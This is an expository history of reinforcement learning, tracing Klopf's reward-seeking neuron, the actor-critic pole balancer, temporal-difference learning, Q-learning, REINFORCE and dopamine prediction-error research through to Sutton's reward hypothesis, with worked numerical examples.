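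One can restate much of this in terms of reward by giving expected sensations a high score and surprising ones a low score. Supporters reply that in later versions of the theory, an agent also seeks information that reduces its uncertainty. They argue that a fixed score for each outcome can't capture the value of that information, because the value depends on what the agent already believes. In the car experiment, the researchers still chose the target position, but they supplied it through the driver's early experience instead of a reward.

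## The pole balancer, temporal-difference learning and the whole agent

Two years after their 1981 report on Klopf's theory, Barto and Sutton took up the task that Michie and Chambers had given BOXES, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Charles Anderson, who like Sutton was one of Barto's graduate students, worked with them. The learning system's only signal from outside was −1 when the pole fell too far or the cart reached the end of its track, and 0 at every other step.

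In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) used two adaptive elements, neuron-like units that change their own weights with experience. One, now usually called the actor, chose the pushes. The other, the critic, learned to predict failure and used changes in its predictions to reward or punish the actor.

### The actor and the critic

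As in BOXES, the possible conditions of the cart and pole are divided into 162 boxes. Input xᵢ is 1 if the system is in box *i* and 0 otherwise. The actor has a weight wᵢ for each box. It adds a little random noise to the weight of the current box, then pushes right if the total is zero or more and left if it is negative. It therefore sometimes pushes right and sometimes left when the weight is near zero, and almost always pushes the same way when the weight is far from zero.

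The critic also has a weight for each box, vᵢ, and its prediction p is the weight of the current box. All these weights start at zero, and they become negative in boxes that tend to lead to failure. At each step the critic computes an internal reward:

r̂ = r + γp(now) − p(one step ago)

Here r is the signal from outside and γ is the discount rate. Let γ be 0.95, and suppose a push moves the system from a box with a prediction of −0.2 to one with −0.6. The pole is still up, so r is 0, but the internal reward is 0.95 × (−0.6) + 0.2 = −0.37. A push back to the first box gives an internal reward of 0.95 × (−0.2) + 0.6 = 0.41. The outside signal is never positive, but the actor still gets a positive internal reward for moving out of danger.

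When the pole falls, no box is active and the current prediction counts as zero. If the critic had predicted −0.6 just before, the internal reward is −1 + 0.6 = −0.4. If it had predicted −1, the internal reward is zero, so a push made when the pole could no longer be kept up is not penalized for the fall.

The two elements use the internal reward to change their weights:

Actor: wᵢ ← wᵢ + αr̂eᵢ

Critic: vᵢ ← vᵢ + βr̂x̄ᵢ

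α and β set the speed of learning. The actor's eligibility, eᵢ, records how recently the system was in box *i* and which way it pushed there. The critic's trace, x̄ᵢ, records only how recently the system was there. Both fade with time:

eᵢ ← δeᵢ + (1 − δ)yxᵢ

x̄ᵢ ← λx̄ᵢ + (1 − λ)xᵢ

δ and λ are between 0 and 1 and set how slowly the records fade, and y is +1 for a push to the right and −1 for a push to the left. After a push to the left, eᵢ is negative. If the internal reward is also negative, their product is positive, and the actor becomes more likely to push right in that box.

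The critic learns by error correction, because its next prediction and the outside signal give it a target for its previous prediction. The actor has no such target, so it must try both pushes.

As in Ashby's homeostat, the outside signal changes only when a variable crosses a limit. But the critic learns to distinguish a steady pole from one about to fall, so the actor can improve while the cart and pole are still within their limits.

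### How it compared with BOXES

The researchers gave each system ten runs on the same simulated cart and pole. A run ended after 100 failures or 500,000 steps, which is about 2.8 hours of simulated time. Unlike most BOXES runs, most runs of the new system reached the step limit first. Within 100 attempts, the new system could keep the pole up for more than 60,000 steps. BOXES averaged about 4,000 steps after a similar number of attempts, according to Politis and Licata (1983), in *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars*.

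Politis and Licata, radar engineers in Michigan, also explained why BOXES was slow. It learned only when it failed, so it learned less often as it improved. The critic supplies an internal reward at every step, even in attempts that never end in failure.

They rebuilt the actor and critic themselves, and in one typical run their version passed 10,000 steps on its 28th attempt. But they reported an error in the program they had received from Barto and Sutton's group in Massachusetts. After they corrected it, the pole reached its limit within one step and the system could not learn, so they replaced the quarter-meter pole with a ten-meter one, which falls more slowly. If the published runs used the same program, their exact figures are doubtful. The method itself still worked, and Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, found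 that the same controller improved with practice on a physical pole.

Jervis and Fallside described the balancing as a by-product of avoiding a cost signal. Nothing in the signal refers to an upright pole. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, a −1 ten steps from now counts as about −0.60, and one a hundred steps from now as about −0.006, so the system does better the longer it postpones failure. Without discounting, it would gain nothing by postponing a fall.

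### Learning a prediction from a later prediction

Sutton developed the critic's rule into a general method for learning to predict. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose Monday's forecast is a 50 percent chance of rain and Tuesday's is 75 percent. The usual way to learn is to wait until Saturday and compare both forecasts with the weather. A temporal-difference method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is available.

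In reinforcement learning, the quantity to predict is the return. If V(s) is the predicted return from state s, and the system moves to state s′ and receives reward r, the temporal-difference error is

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The system then moves V(s) some fraction of the way toward r + γV(s′). Suppose a path leads from A to B to C and then ends, with a reward of 1 for the last step and 0 for the others. The discount γ is 0.9, the fraction is one half, and every prediction starts at zero.

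On the first trip, nothing changes until the system leaves C. The error is then 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V(C) rises to 0.5. On the second trip, the step from B to C gives an error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so V(B) rises to 0.225, although that step brought no reward. On the third trip, the step from A to B gives an error of 0.9 × 0.225 = 0.2025, and V(A) rises to about 0.10. The other predictions continue to improve in the meantime:

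| After trip | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Many | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The reward's influence moves back one state per trip. A fading trace like the critic's speeds this up, because one error can then correct several earlier predictions.

Barto was surprised to find that his student Sutton had improved on the central method of Samuel's checkers program, which also adjusted earlier scores to match later ones. Samuel had to fix one weight to stop the program from scoring every position as zero. In Sutton's version, the reward prevents this, because the error on leaving C is still 1 even if V is zero everywhere.

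Sutton showed why learning from a guess can be better than waiting for the result. Suppose a player reaches a new position, which leads to a familiar one that has lost nine games in ten, and then wins by luck. A method that waits for the result would count the new position as a winner. A temporal-difference method would mark it as poor because it led to the familiar bad position. Sutton proved that temporal-difference methods converge to the right predictions in special cases, and argued that for most real prediction problems they need less memory and are more accurate.

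### Credit for each move

Minsky had asked how to divide the credit for a win among the many decisions behind it. Temporal-difference learning scores each decision one step later, by how much the expected outcome has improved or worsened.

Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, and over its next three moves the estimate changes to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9. Its fourth move wins the game, for a reward of 1. Without discounting, the errors are +0.2, −0.3, +0.5 and +0.1. They add up to 0.5, the difference between the result and the original estimate. The errors always add up to this difference, because every estimate after the first is added once and subtracted once. MENACE would have added beads for all four moves because the game was won, whereas a temporal-difference learner would make the second move less likely because the estimate fell after it.

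The scores are only as accurate as the predictions used to compute them, which are poor at first. Each score also includes the effect of whatever the opponent or the dice did before the next prediction. The error also doesn't show which of a network's many units was responsible. The pole balancer largely avoided this last problem because only one of its inputs was active at a time.

Barto told Communications of the ACM that the method came from animal learning theory, where predictors of reward act as rewards themselves. This is Hull's secondary reinforcement, and Minsky had worried that a machine built this way might end up rewarding itself for useless things. The subtraction in the error gives some protection against this. A machine rewarded for being in a promising state could collect more reward by returning to it repeatedly, but a machine rewarded for the change in its prospects loses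 on leaving what it gained on arriving. If the prediction is 1 in the good state and 0 in the other, and γ is 0.9, the reward is 0.9 for arriving and −1 for leaving.

### Watkins and dynamic programming

In 1987 Philips, the electronics company, sent a researcher named Chris Watkins to a machine learning workshop in California. Bored during a talk, Watkins interrupted to ask about animal learning, and the speaker replied that it had "all been done." Sutton liked the question and gave Watkins some papers in the coffee break, including the one on the pole balancer. Watkins read it repeatedly on the flight home and was captivated, but it seemed unconnected to any existing theory, like "a new small island that had risen by itself."

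Watkins found the theory in the company library, in a 1962 book by Richard Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus. Bellman's method, dynamic programming, finds the best decisions in a Markov decision process by working backward. It starts with the values of the last states, uses them to work out the best actions in the states just before them, and continues back to the beginning. It stores each result to avoid working it out again. The method requires the full table of probabilities and rewards, and it involves no learning. Watkins asked what would happen if a small animal lived inside such a process and had to discover it one state at a time.

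Part of the answer is in the table of trips from A to C, where the agent always moved forward but the values spread backward over several trips, as they do in Bellman's calculation. Samuel had done something similar in the same decade as Bellman, but Barto found no sign that either knew of the other's work. Paul Werbos, working outside artificial intelligence, had seen the connection between dynamic programming and learning in the 1970s.

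Watkins's 1989 thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, introduced an especially simple method called Q-learning. It has no separate actor and critic. For each state s and action a, it stores one number, Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking that action now and the best actions afterwards. After each step it makes the correction

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where max picks the largest Q-value available in the next state.

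The can-collecting robot needs four such numbers. They all start at zero, with γ at 0.9 and β at one half. The robot searches on a high battery and gets 3 cans, so Q(high, search) rises to 1.5. It then searches on a low battery and gets 1 can, so Q(low, search) rises to 0.5. Next it recharges, which brings no cans but returns it to a high battery, where its best option has a value of 1.5. The error is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so Q(low, recharge) rises to 0.675. After three steps, recharging on a low battery has a higher value than searching, although the robot started with no information about what either action leads to. With enough practice, the value of recharging approaches 14.21 and that of searching on a low battery approaches 13.79.

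The 1983 critic predicted how well the actor's current behavior would do, whereas Q-learning, because of the max, estimates the value of the best behavior even while the agent is behaving otherwise. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student, noticed that the proof in Watkins's thesis did not show that the estimates converge with probability 1. He and Watkins published a corrected proof in 1992, which requires, among other things, that the agent keep trying every action in every state.

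That condition is harder to meet than it looks. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested three programs in small mazes. Each also trained on a model of the maze that it built as it went. When Sutton blocked a short path the programs had learned and opened a longer one, the program based on the 1983 system got almost no further reward. The two that used Q-learning found the new path after about 800 steps. In another test, Sutton left the old path open and added a shortcut. Only a program with a bonus for actions it had not tried recently found the shortcut. Watkins later wrote that reinforcement learning is in a sense half an algorithm, and that the other half is the control of exploration.

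### What "best" means

Researchers could already say that the pole balancer did better than BOXES, and the Markov decision process gave them an absolute standard, the optimal policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state, and every finite problem with discounting has at least one optimal policy. Barto, Sutton and Watkins showed how a rule like the 1983 critic's fits into this framework. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented reinforcement learning to control engineers as a simple, direct way to do adaptive optimal control. They distinguished optimization from tracking, in which a controller follows a path specified in advance.

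The framework only partly justified the pole balancer. Conditions in the same box can have different consequences, so the boxes are not Markov states. The proofs for Q-learning also assume that every state has its own entry in a table, which is impossible in a large problem.

Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, was the first striking success, and it went well beyond what the proofs covered. In the early 1990s it learned by playing against itself, using a temporal-difference method to train a neural network to evaluate positions. With little built-in knowledge of the game, it came close to the level of the world's strongest players, whereas Samuel's program had learned to beat Samuel but not experts.

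Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions. Barto estimated that conventional dynamic programming would have needed over 1,000 years to go through them once on the fastest computers of the day. TD-Gammon took far less time, needing upwards of a million games, because it learned from positions that came up in play. Learning from a single number had a reputation for being slow, and it is slower than supervised learning, but here it was faster than dynamic programming, the only method guaranteed to find the best strategy.

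A few years later another of Barto's students, Robert Crites, used the same approach to control four simulated elevators in a ten-story building. Barto tried to write down the probabilities for the corresponding Markov decision process and couldn't, because they depended on interactions among too many passengers, buttons and cars. Learning didn't require these probabilities, and after 60,000 hours of simulated operation, the learned controllers did better than the best rules the researchers knew of. Although nobody could write out the mathematical model, it still defined the system's goal.

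### From the neuron to the agent

The Air Force project that Barto and Sutton reported on in 1981 began in 1977 as a study of goal-seeking components for intelligent machines. In their 1983 paper, which continued this work, Barto and colleagues argued that elements inside a network face learning problems at least as difficult as balancing the pole. Most neurons affect the world only through other neurons and muscles, so each would have to learn from consequences it cannot trace. The researchers used the cart and pole to represent this problem and studied how well a single neuron-like element could handle it.

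But the pole balancer had only one element that chose actions, so one could just as well regard the whole controller as the learner. In a Markov decision process, the learner is a single whole agent with one reward function, and the definition of optimal behavior doesn't mention the agent's parts. In Sutton's maze programs, the world outputs the next state and a single number for reward, and the task is to maximize the average reward.

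| | Klopf's neuron | Pole balancer | Agent in a Markov decision process |
|---|---|---|---|
| What seeks the goal | Each neuron | The actor, with help from the critic | The whole system |
| What it seeks | Depolarization minus hyperpolarization | Internal reward, based on predicted failure | Expected return |
| Source of reward | Any input | The critic, using a failure signal from outside | The environment |
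| Who sets it | Evolution, largely through the limbic system | The designers, by defining failure | Whoever writes the reward function |

The change removed a difficulty in Klopf's theory, which relied on the limbic system to keep self-interested neurons working for the animal. When the whole system has a single score, its parts have no separate goals to reconcile.

It also changed generalized reinforcement. In Klopf's neuron, learning altered what counted as a reward, because a stronger synapse delivered more pleasure. In a Markov decision process, the reward function stays fixed and the agent learns the value function. A state that leads to reward becomes attractive, as a signal did for Klopf's neuron, but only because the agent predicts reward from it, and later experience can correct that prediction. If the reward at the end of the path from A to C disappears, the agent's predictions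 eventually fall back to zero.

By the time of TD-Gammon, the goal belonged to the whole agent rather than the individual neuron. TD-Gammon's network learned by backpropagation, which uses the error in the output to calculate how each connection should change. Its hidden units never tried out alternatives or received a reward. Barto and Sutton had earlier trained multilayer networks by reinforcement learning, but Barto recalled that backpropagation was much faster. He doubted, however, that many people find it plausible as an account of the brain. Sutton and Barto dedicated the second edition of their textbook to Klopf's memory.

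## What became of the self-interested neuron

In the 1980s Barto explored an alternative to backpropagation in which every unit in a network learns from reward. In his 1985 paper on "self-interested neuron-like computing elements", he borrowed from game theory, treating a network as a group of players that each prefer some outcomes and may have to cooperate to get them.

### Teams of reward-seeking units

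Each of Klopf's neurons had its own reward, its voltage, whereas in Barto's networks a critic sent the same reward to every unit. Units that share a reward have no conflict of interest, but each unit gets that reward whether it helped or not. One can build a network by hand to carry out almost any operation, as Barto and Anderson (1985) observed in *Structural Learning In Connectionist Systems*, but it is much harder to devise a rule that lets a network learn an operation.

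Barto's units fire at random, with a probability p that depends on the weighted sum of their inputs. The randomness makes each unit try both firing and staying silent. After each trial, every weight changes by

Δw = α[r(y − p) + λ(1 − r)(1 − y − p)]x

where x is the input, y is 1 if the unit fired and 0 if it didn't, and r is 1 for a reward and 0 for a penalty. α sets the speed of learning, and λ, usually small, sets how much penalties count. Suppose a unit fires when p is 0.6, with x at 1, α at 0.5 and λ at 0.1. A reward raises the weight by 0.2, and a penalty lowers it by 0.03. In Barto's simulations, networks of these units learned tasks that no single layer can perform. A simple example of such a task is to fire when exactly one of two inputs is on.

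Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave a mathematical reason why such teams can learn. In the simplest version of Williams's rule, called REINFORCE, each weight changes by

Δw = α(r − b)(y − p)x

where b is a baseline, such as the average of recent rewards. Williams proved that, averaged over many trials, these changes move the whole network's weights in a direction that increases the expected reward. If all the weights learn at the same speed, it is the direction of steepest increase.

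The proof is easy to follow for one unit with x at 1 and b at 0. Let r₁ be the average reward when the unit fires and r₀ the average when it doesn't, whatever the other units do. The unit fires with probability p, and its weight then changes by αr₁(1 − p) on average. With probability 1 − p it stays silent, and the weight changes by −αr₀p. The overall average is

αp(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

The expected reward is pr₁ + (1 − p)r₀. In the type of unit Williams used here, p rises at a rate of p(1 − p) as the weight increases, so the expected reward rises at a rate of p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀), which is the same expression without α. The unit therefore climbs the slope of the whole network's reward, although its rule uses only its own input, its own output and the shared reward.

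The baseline doesn't affect this average, but it can change what the unit learns. Suppose firing brings a reward of 2 and silence a reward of 1. With b at 0, either choice becomes more likely each time the unit makes it, so a run of silent trials can leave the unit stuck on silence, the worse choice. With b at 1.5, silence counts as a punishment. Michie had made the same change when he measured each game's result against the average of past results.

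### Why a shared reward is slow

Williams reported that REINFORCE was generally very slow even when it succeeded. It was slower still when a single reward came at the end of a long episode, because the rule then spreads credit or blame evenly over every step. He also had no proof that it would settle on a good solution. The simplest case of REINFORCE is the learning automaton that ignores penalties, which can settle permanently on the worse of two actions.

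Learning becomes even slower as a network grows. Suppose the reward is the number of units that fire, and each of 101 units fires half the time. A unit adds 1 to the reward by firing, but the other 100 units make the reward vary with a standard deviation of 5. It takes about 100 trials for the typical error in an estimate of the unit's effect to shrink to the size of the effect itself. With 10,001 units, it takes about 10,000 trials. Backpropagation avoids this noise by calculating each unit's effect from the connections between that unit and the output.

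Williams showed that the two methods can be combined. A network can choose its outputs at random and learn from reward, while backpropagation computes how the units inside it should change. Many methods that now train language models by reward descend from this combination, keeping Williams's rule but treating the whole network as one learner.

Some researchers continued to study teams. In 2011 Philip Thomas, a student of Barto's, introduced coagent networks, in which the rest of the network is part of the environment of each module, or coagent. A coagent learns from its own input and output and from a temporal-difference error that a critic broadcasts to all the coagents. In 2020 James Kostas, Chris Nota and Thomas extended the theory to coagents that act at different times and rates, as neurons do. Coagents can learn where backpropagation can't be used, for example when a component's output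 jumps between fixed choices. But their credit still comes from a shared signal, which is noisy in large networks, as it was for Barto's units.

Klopf was therefore right that a system can learn even if each of its parts pursues only its own reward. But the proofs depend on all the parts receiving the same reward, one that measures how well the whole system is doing, and his theory didn't provide such a reward.

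### Klopf's second neuron

Klopf himself moved away from the reward-seeking neuron. Klopf (1988), in *A neuronal model of classical conditioning*, proposed a "drive-reinforcement" neuron, which learns from changes in signals instead of their levels. When a neuron's firing rate y changes, each input weight changes by

Δw(t) = Δy(t) × [c₁|w(t − 1)|Δx(t − 1) + … + c₅|w(t − 5)|Δx(t − 5)]

Time runs in half-second steps, and Δx is the change in the input at an earlier step. Only increases count. The constants decrease from c₁ to c₅, so a signal that began half a second before the change in firing has the greatest effect, and one that began three seconds before has none.

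Suppose a bell starts half a second before food and stops as the food arrives. The food makes the neuron fire at a rate of 0.5, and the bell alone makes it fire at a rate equal to the bell's weight, which starts at 0.1. If c₁ is 1 and we ignore the drop in firing when the food ends, the first trial adds 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.04 to the bell's weight. The next five trials add 0.050, 0.059, 0.062, 0.059 and 0.048. Learning starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as the weight approaches 0.5. Klopf cited evidence that animals in Pavlovian experiments learn along the same S-shaped curve. In Rescorla and Wagner's equation, by contrast, the first trial always brings the largest gain.

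Klopf simulated one neuron with eight synapses, enough to represent three signals and either food or a shock. The simulated neuron reproduced blocking and many other Pavlovian effects. It also corrected an error in a model of Pavlovian conditioning that Sutton and Barto had published in 1981, which predicted that a signal overlapping with the food would come to suppress the response.

Under the 1972 rules, a synapse could change only after the neuron had fired. The new rule drops this condition. Klopf recounts that Barto and Sutton had found it unnecessary for explaining Pavlovian conditioning. Without it, the neuron learns to anticipate events, but the rule has no mechanism for finding actions that bring reward. Klopf hoped that instrumental learning would emerge in networks of these neurons, but he had not yet simulated any.

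Klopf also reversed part of his account of reward. In 1972 he had proposed that the limbic system rewarded neurons by exciting them. In 1988 he noted that the brain's reward centers seemed to use inhibitory transmitters, which might act as "stop" signals, and its punishment centers excitatory ones, which might act as "start" signals. He suggested that the goal of a network of drive-reinforcement neurons might be to reduce drives, an idea much closer to Hull's theory than to the heterostat.

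Nearly all of Klopf's evidence came from the behavior of whole animals, which depends on many neurons working together. He said that testing the rule properly would require controlling the inputs to a single neuron and measuring how its synapses changed.

### Rewarding one cell at a time

The Air Force had already paid for experiments on whether a single cell can learn from reward. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Intelligence* (Stein and Belluzzi, 1984) describes experiments mainly on thin slices of rat hippocampus, in which a cell is cut off from many of its normal connections. The researchers placed a fine glass pipette against one cell to record its firing and inject tiny amounts of a drug. They defined a "burst" for each cell as a number of impulses that it reached in only 2 percent of half-second samples. A computer injected the drug after every burst, as an experimenter feeds a rat after every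 lever press.

Extra firing could simply mean that the drug stimulates the cell. To check, Stein and Belluzzi also gave each cell a matching series of injections that weren't triggered by its bursts. If a burst had just occurred, they delayed the injection by three seconds.

| Drug in the slice experiments | Number of experiments | More bursts, with full controls | More bursts, controls missing | No learning |
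|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine after bursts | 17 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Dopamine regardless of bursts | 12 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Cocaine after bursts | 48 | 11 | 12 | 25 |
| Cocaine regardless of bursts | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Saline after bursts | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Dopamine succeeded in 9 of 17 cells, or 53 percent. Stein and Belluzzi adjusted this rate to about 70 percent, reasoning that only three quarters of such cells respond to dopamine. The cells also differed from rats in some ways. Rewarding every second burst made bursting decline, whereas a rat will keep pressing a lever when every second press is rewarded. Cells that had lost the learned bursting relearned it no faster than they had first learned it.

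These results support the idea that one cell can learn from reward, but not Klopf's account of what the reward is. He thought any excitation could act as the reward. In the slices, dopamine's immediate effect was usually to quiet the cell, yet bursts became more frequent. Stein and Belluzzi concluded that the reward was a particular chemical, whether or not it excited the cell. Their list of drugs didn't include glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, which would have tested Klopf's account more directly.

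Later work on *Aplysia*, a large sea slug, connected a single cell's learning to an animal's behavior. In *Operant Reward Learning in Aplysia*, Brembs, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2002) rewarded slugs for a feeding movement and found lasting changes in B51, a neuron critical for that movement. They then isolated B51 neurons and gave them dopamine just after they had been active. These neurons changed in similar ways and became easier to trigger.

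### A record at the synapse

Klopf's idea of eligibility has fared better. In 2014 Sho Yagishita and colleagues tested it on single synapses in slices of mouse striatum, a brain region that helps select actions. They used one flash of light to release glutamate at a synapse while making the receiving neuron fire, and another to make nearby fibers release dopamine. The spine, the small bump on which the synapse sits, grew only if dopamine arrived between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the glutamate. Klopf had estimated a similar timing from experiments on whole animals.

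Activity at the synapse primed the cell to produce a burst of cyclic AMP, a messenger molecule, if dopamine followed soon enough. Stein and Belluzzi had guessed in 1984 that recent firing would leave calcium in the cell, and that calcium and dopamine together would raise the level of cyclic AMP.

*Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine* describes a firing pattern that normally weakens hippocampal synapses but strengthens them if dopamine arrives afterward. *Postsynaptic burst reactivation of hippocampal neurons enables associative plasticity* reports a trace that lasts for minutes. Pairing the activity of two cells had no visible effect at first, but the synapse grew stronger if the receiving cell fired bursts several minutes later in the presence of dopamine. This result is closer to Klopf's theory because the neuron's own later activity also mattered. However,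 a reviewer of the second paper pointed out that the slices came from animals 12 to 19 days old and were kept at 24 to 26°C. The trace might fade sooner in an adult brain at body temperature.

### Dopamine and temporal-difference error

In all of these experiments, a researcher decided when the dopamine arrived. In a living brain, it comes mostly from small groups of neurons in the midbrain. Wolfram Schultz had recorded from these neurons, one at a time, in monkeys learning that a light or sound came before a drop of juice. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the neurons' firing matched the temporal-difference error.

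Suppose the juice is worth 1, the prediction is 0 before the light appears and 1 afterward, and there is no discounting:

| Event | Reward | Change in prediction | Error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice before any training | 1 | 0 | 1 | Fire a burst |
| Light after training | 0 | +1 | 1 | Fire a burst |
| Juice at the expected time | 1 | −1 | 0 | No change |
| No juice at the expected time | 0 | −1 | −1 | Pause |

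The pause is the most striking part of the match, since nothing happens at that moment except that the monkey's expectation fails. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues (2013) later used Kamin's blocking procedure to test whether bursts of dopamine firing cause learning. Rats that already expect sugar after one signal normally learn little about a second signal presented with it. But when the researchers used light to make dopamine neurons fire as the sugar arrived, the rats learned about the second signal too.

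### One signal for many cells

The shape of dopamine neurons suggests that they broadcast their signal. In 2009 Wakoto Matsuda and colleagues traced single dopamine neurons in rats and estimated that each could influence about 75,000 cells in the striatum. Montague, Dayan and colleagues had already argued in *Using Aperiodic Reinforcement for Directed Self-Organization During Development* that so few neurons serving such a large area must be sending a single number. In their model, a synapse changes in proportion to its input, the receiving cell's activity and the broadcast error.

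They tested the model on simulated eye muscles, which were initially so unbalanced that the eye was stuck in one corner of its range. The simulated brain predicted a reward for moving the eye, but the eye didn't move, so the error, a single number broadcast to all the connections, was negative and they all weakened. The connections responsible for the imbalance weakened fastest, and after about 400 rounds the eye could move freely. Once movement was fully predicted, it no longer produced an error. The same error signal then trained the system on a rarer reward, for pointing the center of the eye at an object, and by 2,000 rounds the system had learned to aim.

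This arrangement is specialized reinforcement, which Klopf had rejected. Dopamine comes from particular cells and acts on particular receptors, and it makes some cells in the striatum more excitable and others less. On Klopf's account, a cell that receives strong excitation but no dopamine would be well rewarded, yet in Yagishita's experiments the synapses of such cells didn't grow. The size of the dopamine signal also depends on what the animal expected, not on the receiving cell's voltage.

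One could save a looser version of the theory by saying that each neuron seeks dopamine instead of excitation. Its learning rule would then resemble the rules used by Barto's units and the actor in the pole balancer. But the reward would measure how well the animal was doing, so the neuron would have no interest separate from the animal's.

Dopamine neurons do not all broadcast exactly the same signal. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reported that, given the same drop of juice, some of a mouse's dopamine neurons responded as if it were better than expected and others as if it were worse. They proposed that the neurons together represent a range of possible rewards instead of a single average. Other researchers have found dopamine signals related to movement, and signals that differ from one part of the striatum to another. The brain may therefore send out several related numbers, each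 to many cells.

### Does dopamine look forward or back?

In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues challenged the prediction-error account of dopamine. They proposed that an animal learns by looking back from a reward to find what usually comes before it. On this view, dopamine marks events that may have causes worth learning, and its resemblance to a prediction error is partly a coincidence.

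In one of their experiments, mice received drops of sugar water at random times, with no warning. If dopamine signals error, the response to each drop should stay the same or shrink as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, dopamine release grew over many drops.

Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard replied with an experiment on extra rewards. If an odor comes before each of 30 drops of water, and the experimenter adds 30 more drops without it, a mouse looking back from a drop would find the odor only half the time, so the odor should matter less. It did when the extra drops came without warning. But when a second odor announced them, the first odor kept its effect on both licking and dopamine, although it came before only half the drops. Lechen Qian and colleagues, who ran the study, could explain this with a temporal-difference model. Unannounced drops make waiting more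 valuable, so the first odor is less of an improvement. If a second odor announces the extra drops, the mouse can tell that none is due until it smells that odor.

Dennis Burke, Namboodiri and colleagues answered with evidence about the speed of learning. Mice that received a signal and a reward every ten minutes needed about a tenth as many pairings as mice that received them every minute, so both groups learned in about the same total time. The looking-back model predicts this relationship, but a temporal-difference learner that corrects a fixed fraction of each error wouldn't produce it, though one could give it a learning speed that depends on the time between rewards.

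The original 1997 match fits both accounts, but later results show that each needs some revision. The temporal-difference account depends heavily on what one assumes the animal can tell about its situation, which makes it flexible and harder to refute. The looking-back account has to explain why a second odor should protect the first. In both accounts, specialized neurons send the signal to many others, so confirming either one would not revive the idea of a neuron that seeks excitation.

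### Cells that seek quiet

A recent theory gives the individual cell a goal again, but nearly the opposite of the one Klopf gave it. In *A Foundational Theory for Decentralized Sensory Learning*, Mårtensson, Enander and colleagues (2025) at the company IntuiCell argue that every signal a cell receives is a problem, and that the cell acts to make the signal go away. They present the theory as a series of conjectures supported by known biology. In a single-celled organism, the signal might indicate a shortage of nutrients and end when the cell finds food. In an animal, neurons pass such signals on to cells that can deal with them. Each neuron adjusts its synapses to reduce its own input over time, and the theory requires no broadcast reward.

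Their main illustration is an experiment with an amoeba separated from food by a barrier of a potentially harmful chemical. The chemical at first stopped the amoeba from reaching out, but its need for food eventually drove it across. It crossed much faster the next time, though only if the barrier was the same chemical. A single cell can evidently adapt its behavior without a nervous system. The experiment doesn't show that the cell was reducing its total input, since an amoeba that maximized its food supply would also have crossed.

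The theory also has a difficulty like one of Klopf's. His neuron could have cheated by turning up all its excitatory weights, and a cell that seeks quiet could cheat by losing its receptors, which would silence the signal without solving the problem behind it. Mårtensson and colleagues answer that natural selection removes organisms that do this, and Ashby's example of the girl who could not feel pain shows why. But this answer makes survival the real standard, and a cell can't measure its animal's survival from its own input.

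## The reward hypothesis and how it came to cover every goal

Klopf's theory was about cells, so experimenters could test it with a fine enough electrode. In 2004 Sutton posted a much broader claim on his website, the reward hypothesis, which can't be settled that way. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing a sum of rewards, or at least that this is a good way to think of them.

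Writers differ on whom to credit for the hypothesis. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, names Sutton alone. The course slides *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) add Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University who gave a lecture on the hypothesis in 2017. Sutton and Barto's textbook says that Littman suggested it, citing a personal communication. Probably Littman suggested the idea and Sutton was the first to put it in writing.

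According to Bochman's course notes, *Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Littman's lecture adapts the old saying about teaching a man to fish. Giving him a fish is like traditional programming, and teaching him to fish is like supervised learning. Reinforcement learning is like giving him a need for fish and leaving him to work out the rest.

### What the wording commits one to

The phrase "goals and purposes" has to cover every case, including the rat that presses a lever for food, Ashby's animal staying within its limits, and much odder ones. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, describe someone reading a novel who comes to a splash of dark fluid on a wall and wants to know how it got there. The wish disappears once the reader finds out. A reward for finding out would have to arrive once and then stop,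 so the state would need to include what the reader already knows.

"Well thought of" is the most cautious phrase in the hypothesis, because it doesn't require anyone to have a reward signal in their head. Sutton took a similar view of goals in a 2016 note, which Matuschak summarizes in *Rich Sutton*. Borrowing from Dennett, Sutton proposed that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to see the system as having one, so whether a thermostat has a goal depends partly on who is looking. But the hypothesis also describes reward as "received", and an agent can't receive something that exists only in an observer's mind.

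Maximizing an "expected value" ignores risk. If a robot gets a reward of 1 per can, five cans for certain are worth the same as an even chance of ten or none. A designer who wants a cautious robot has to change the rewards, for example by making ten cans worth only 8. Littman listed risk aversion among the challenges to the hypothesis.

The "cumulative sum" adds up rewards over time, but the wording doesn't include a discount rate. This omission matters because the can-collecting robot's best policy depended on that rate, so the same rewards can correspond to two different goals.

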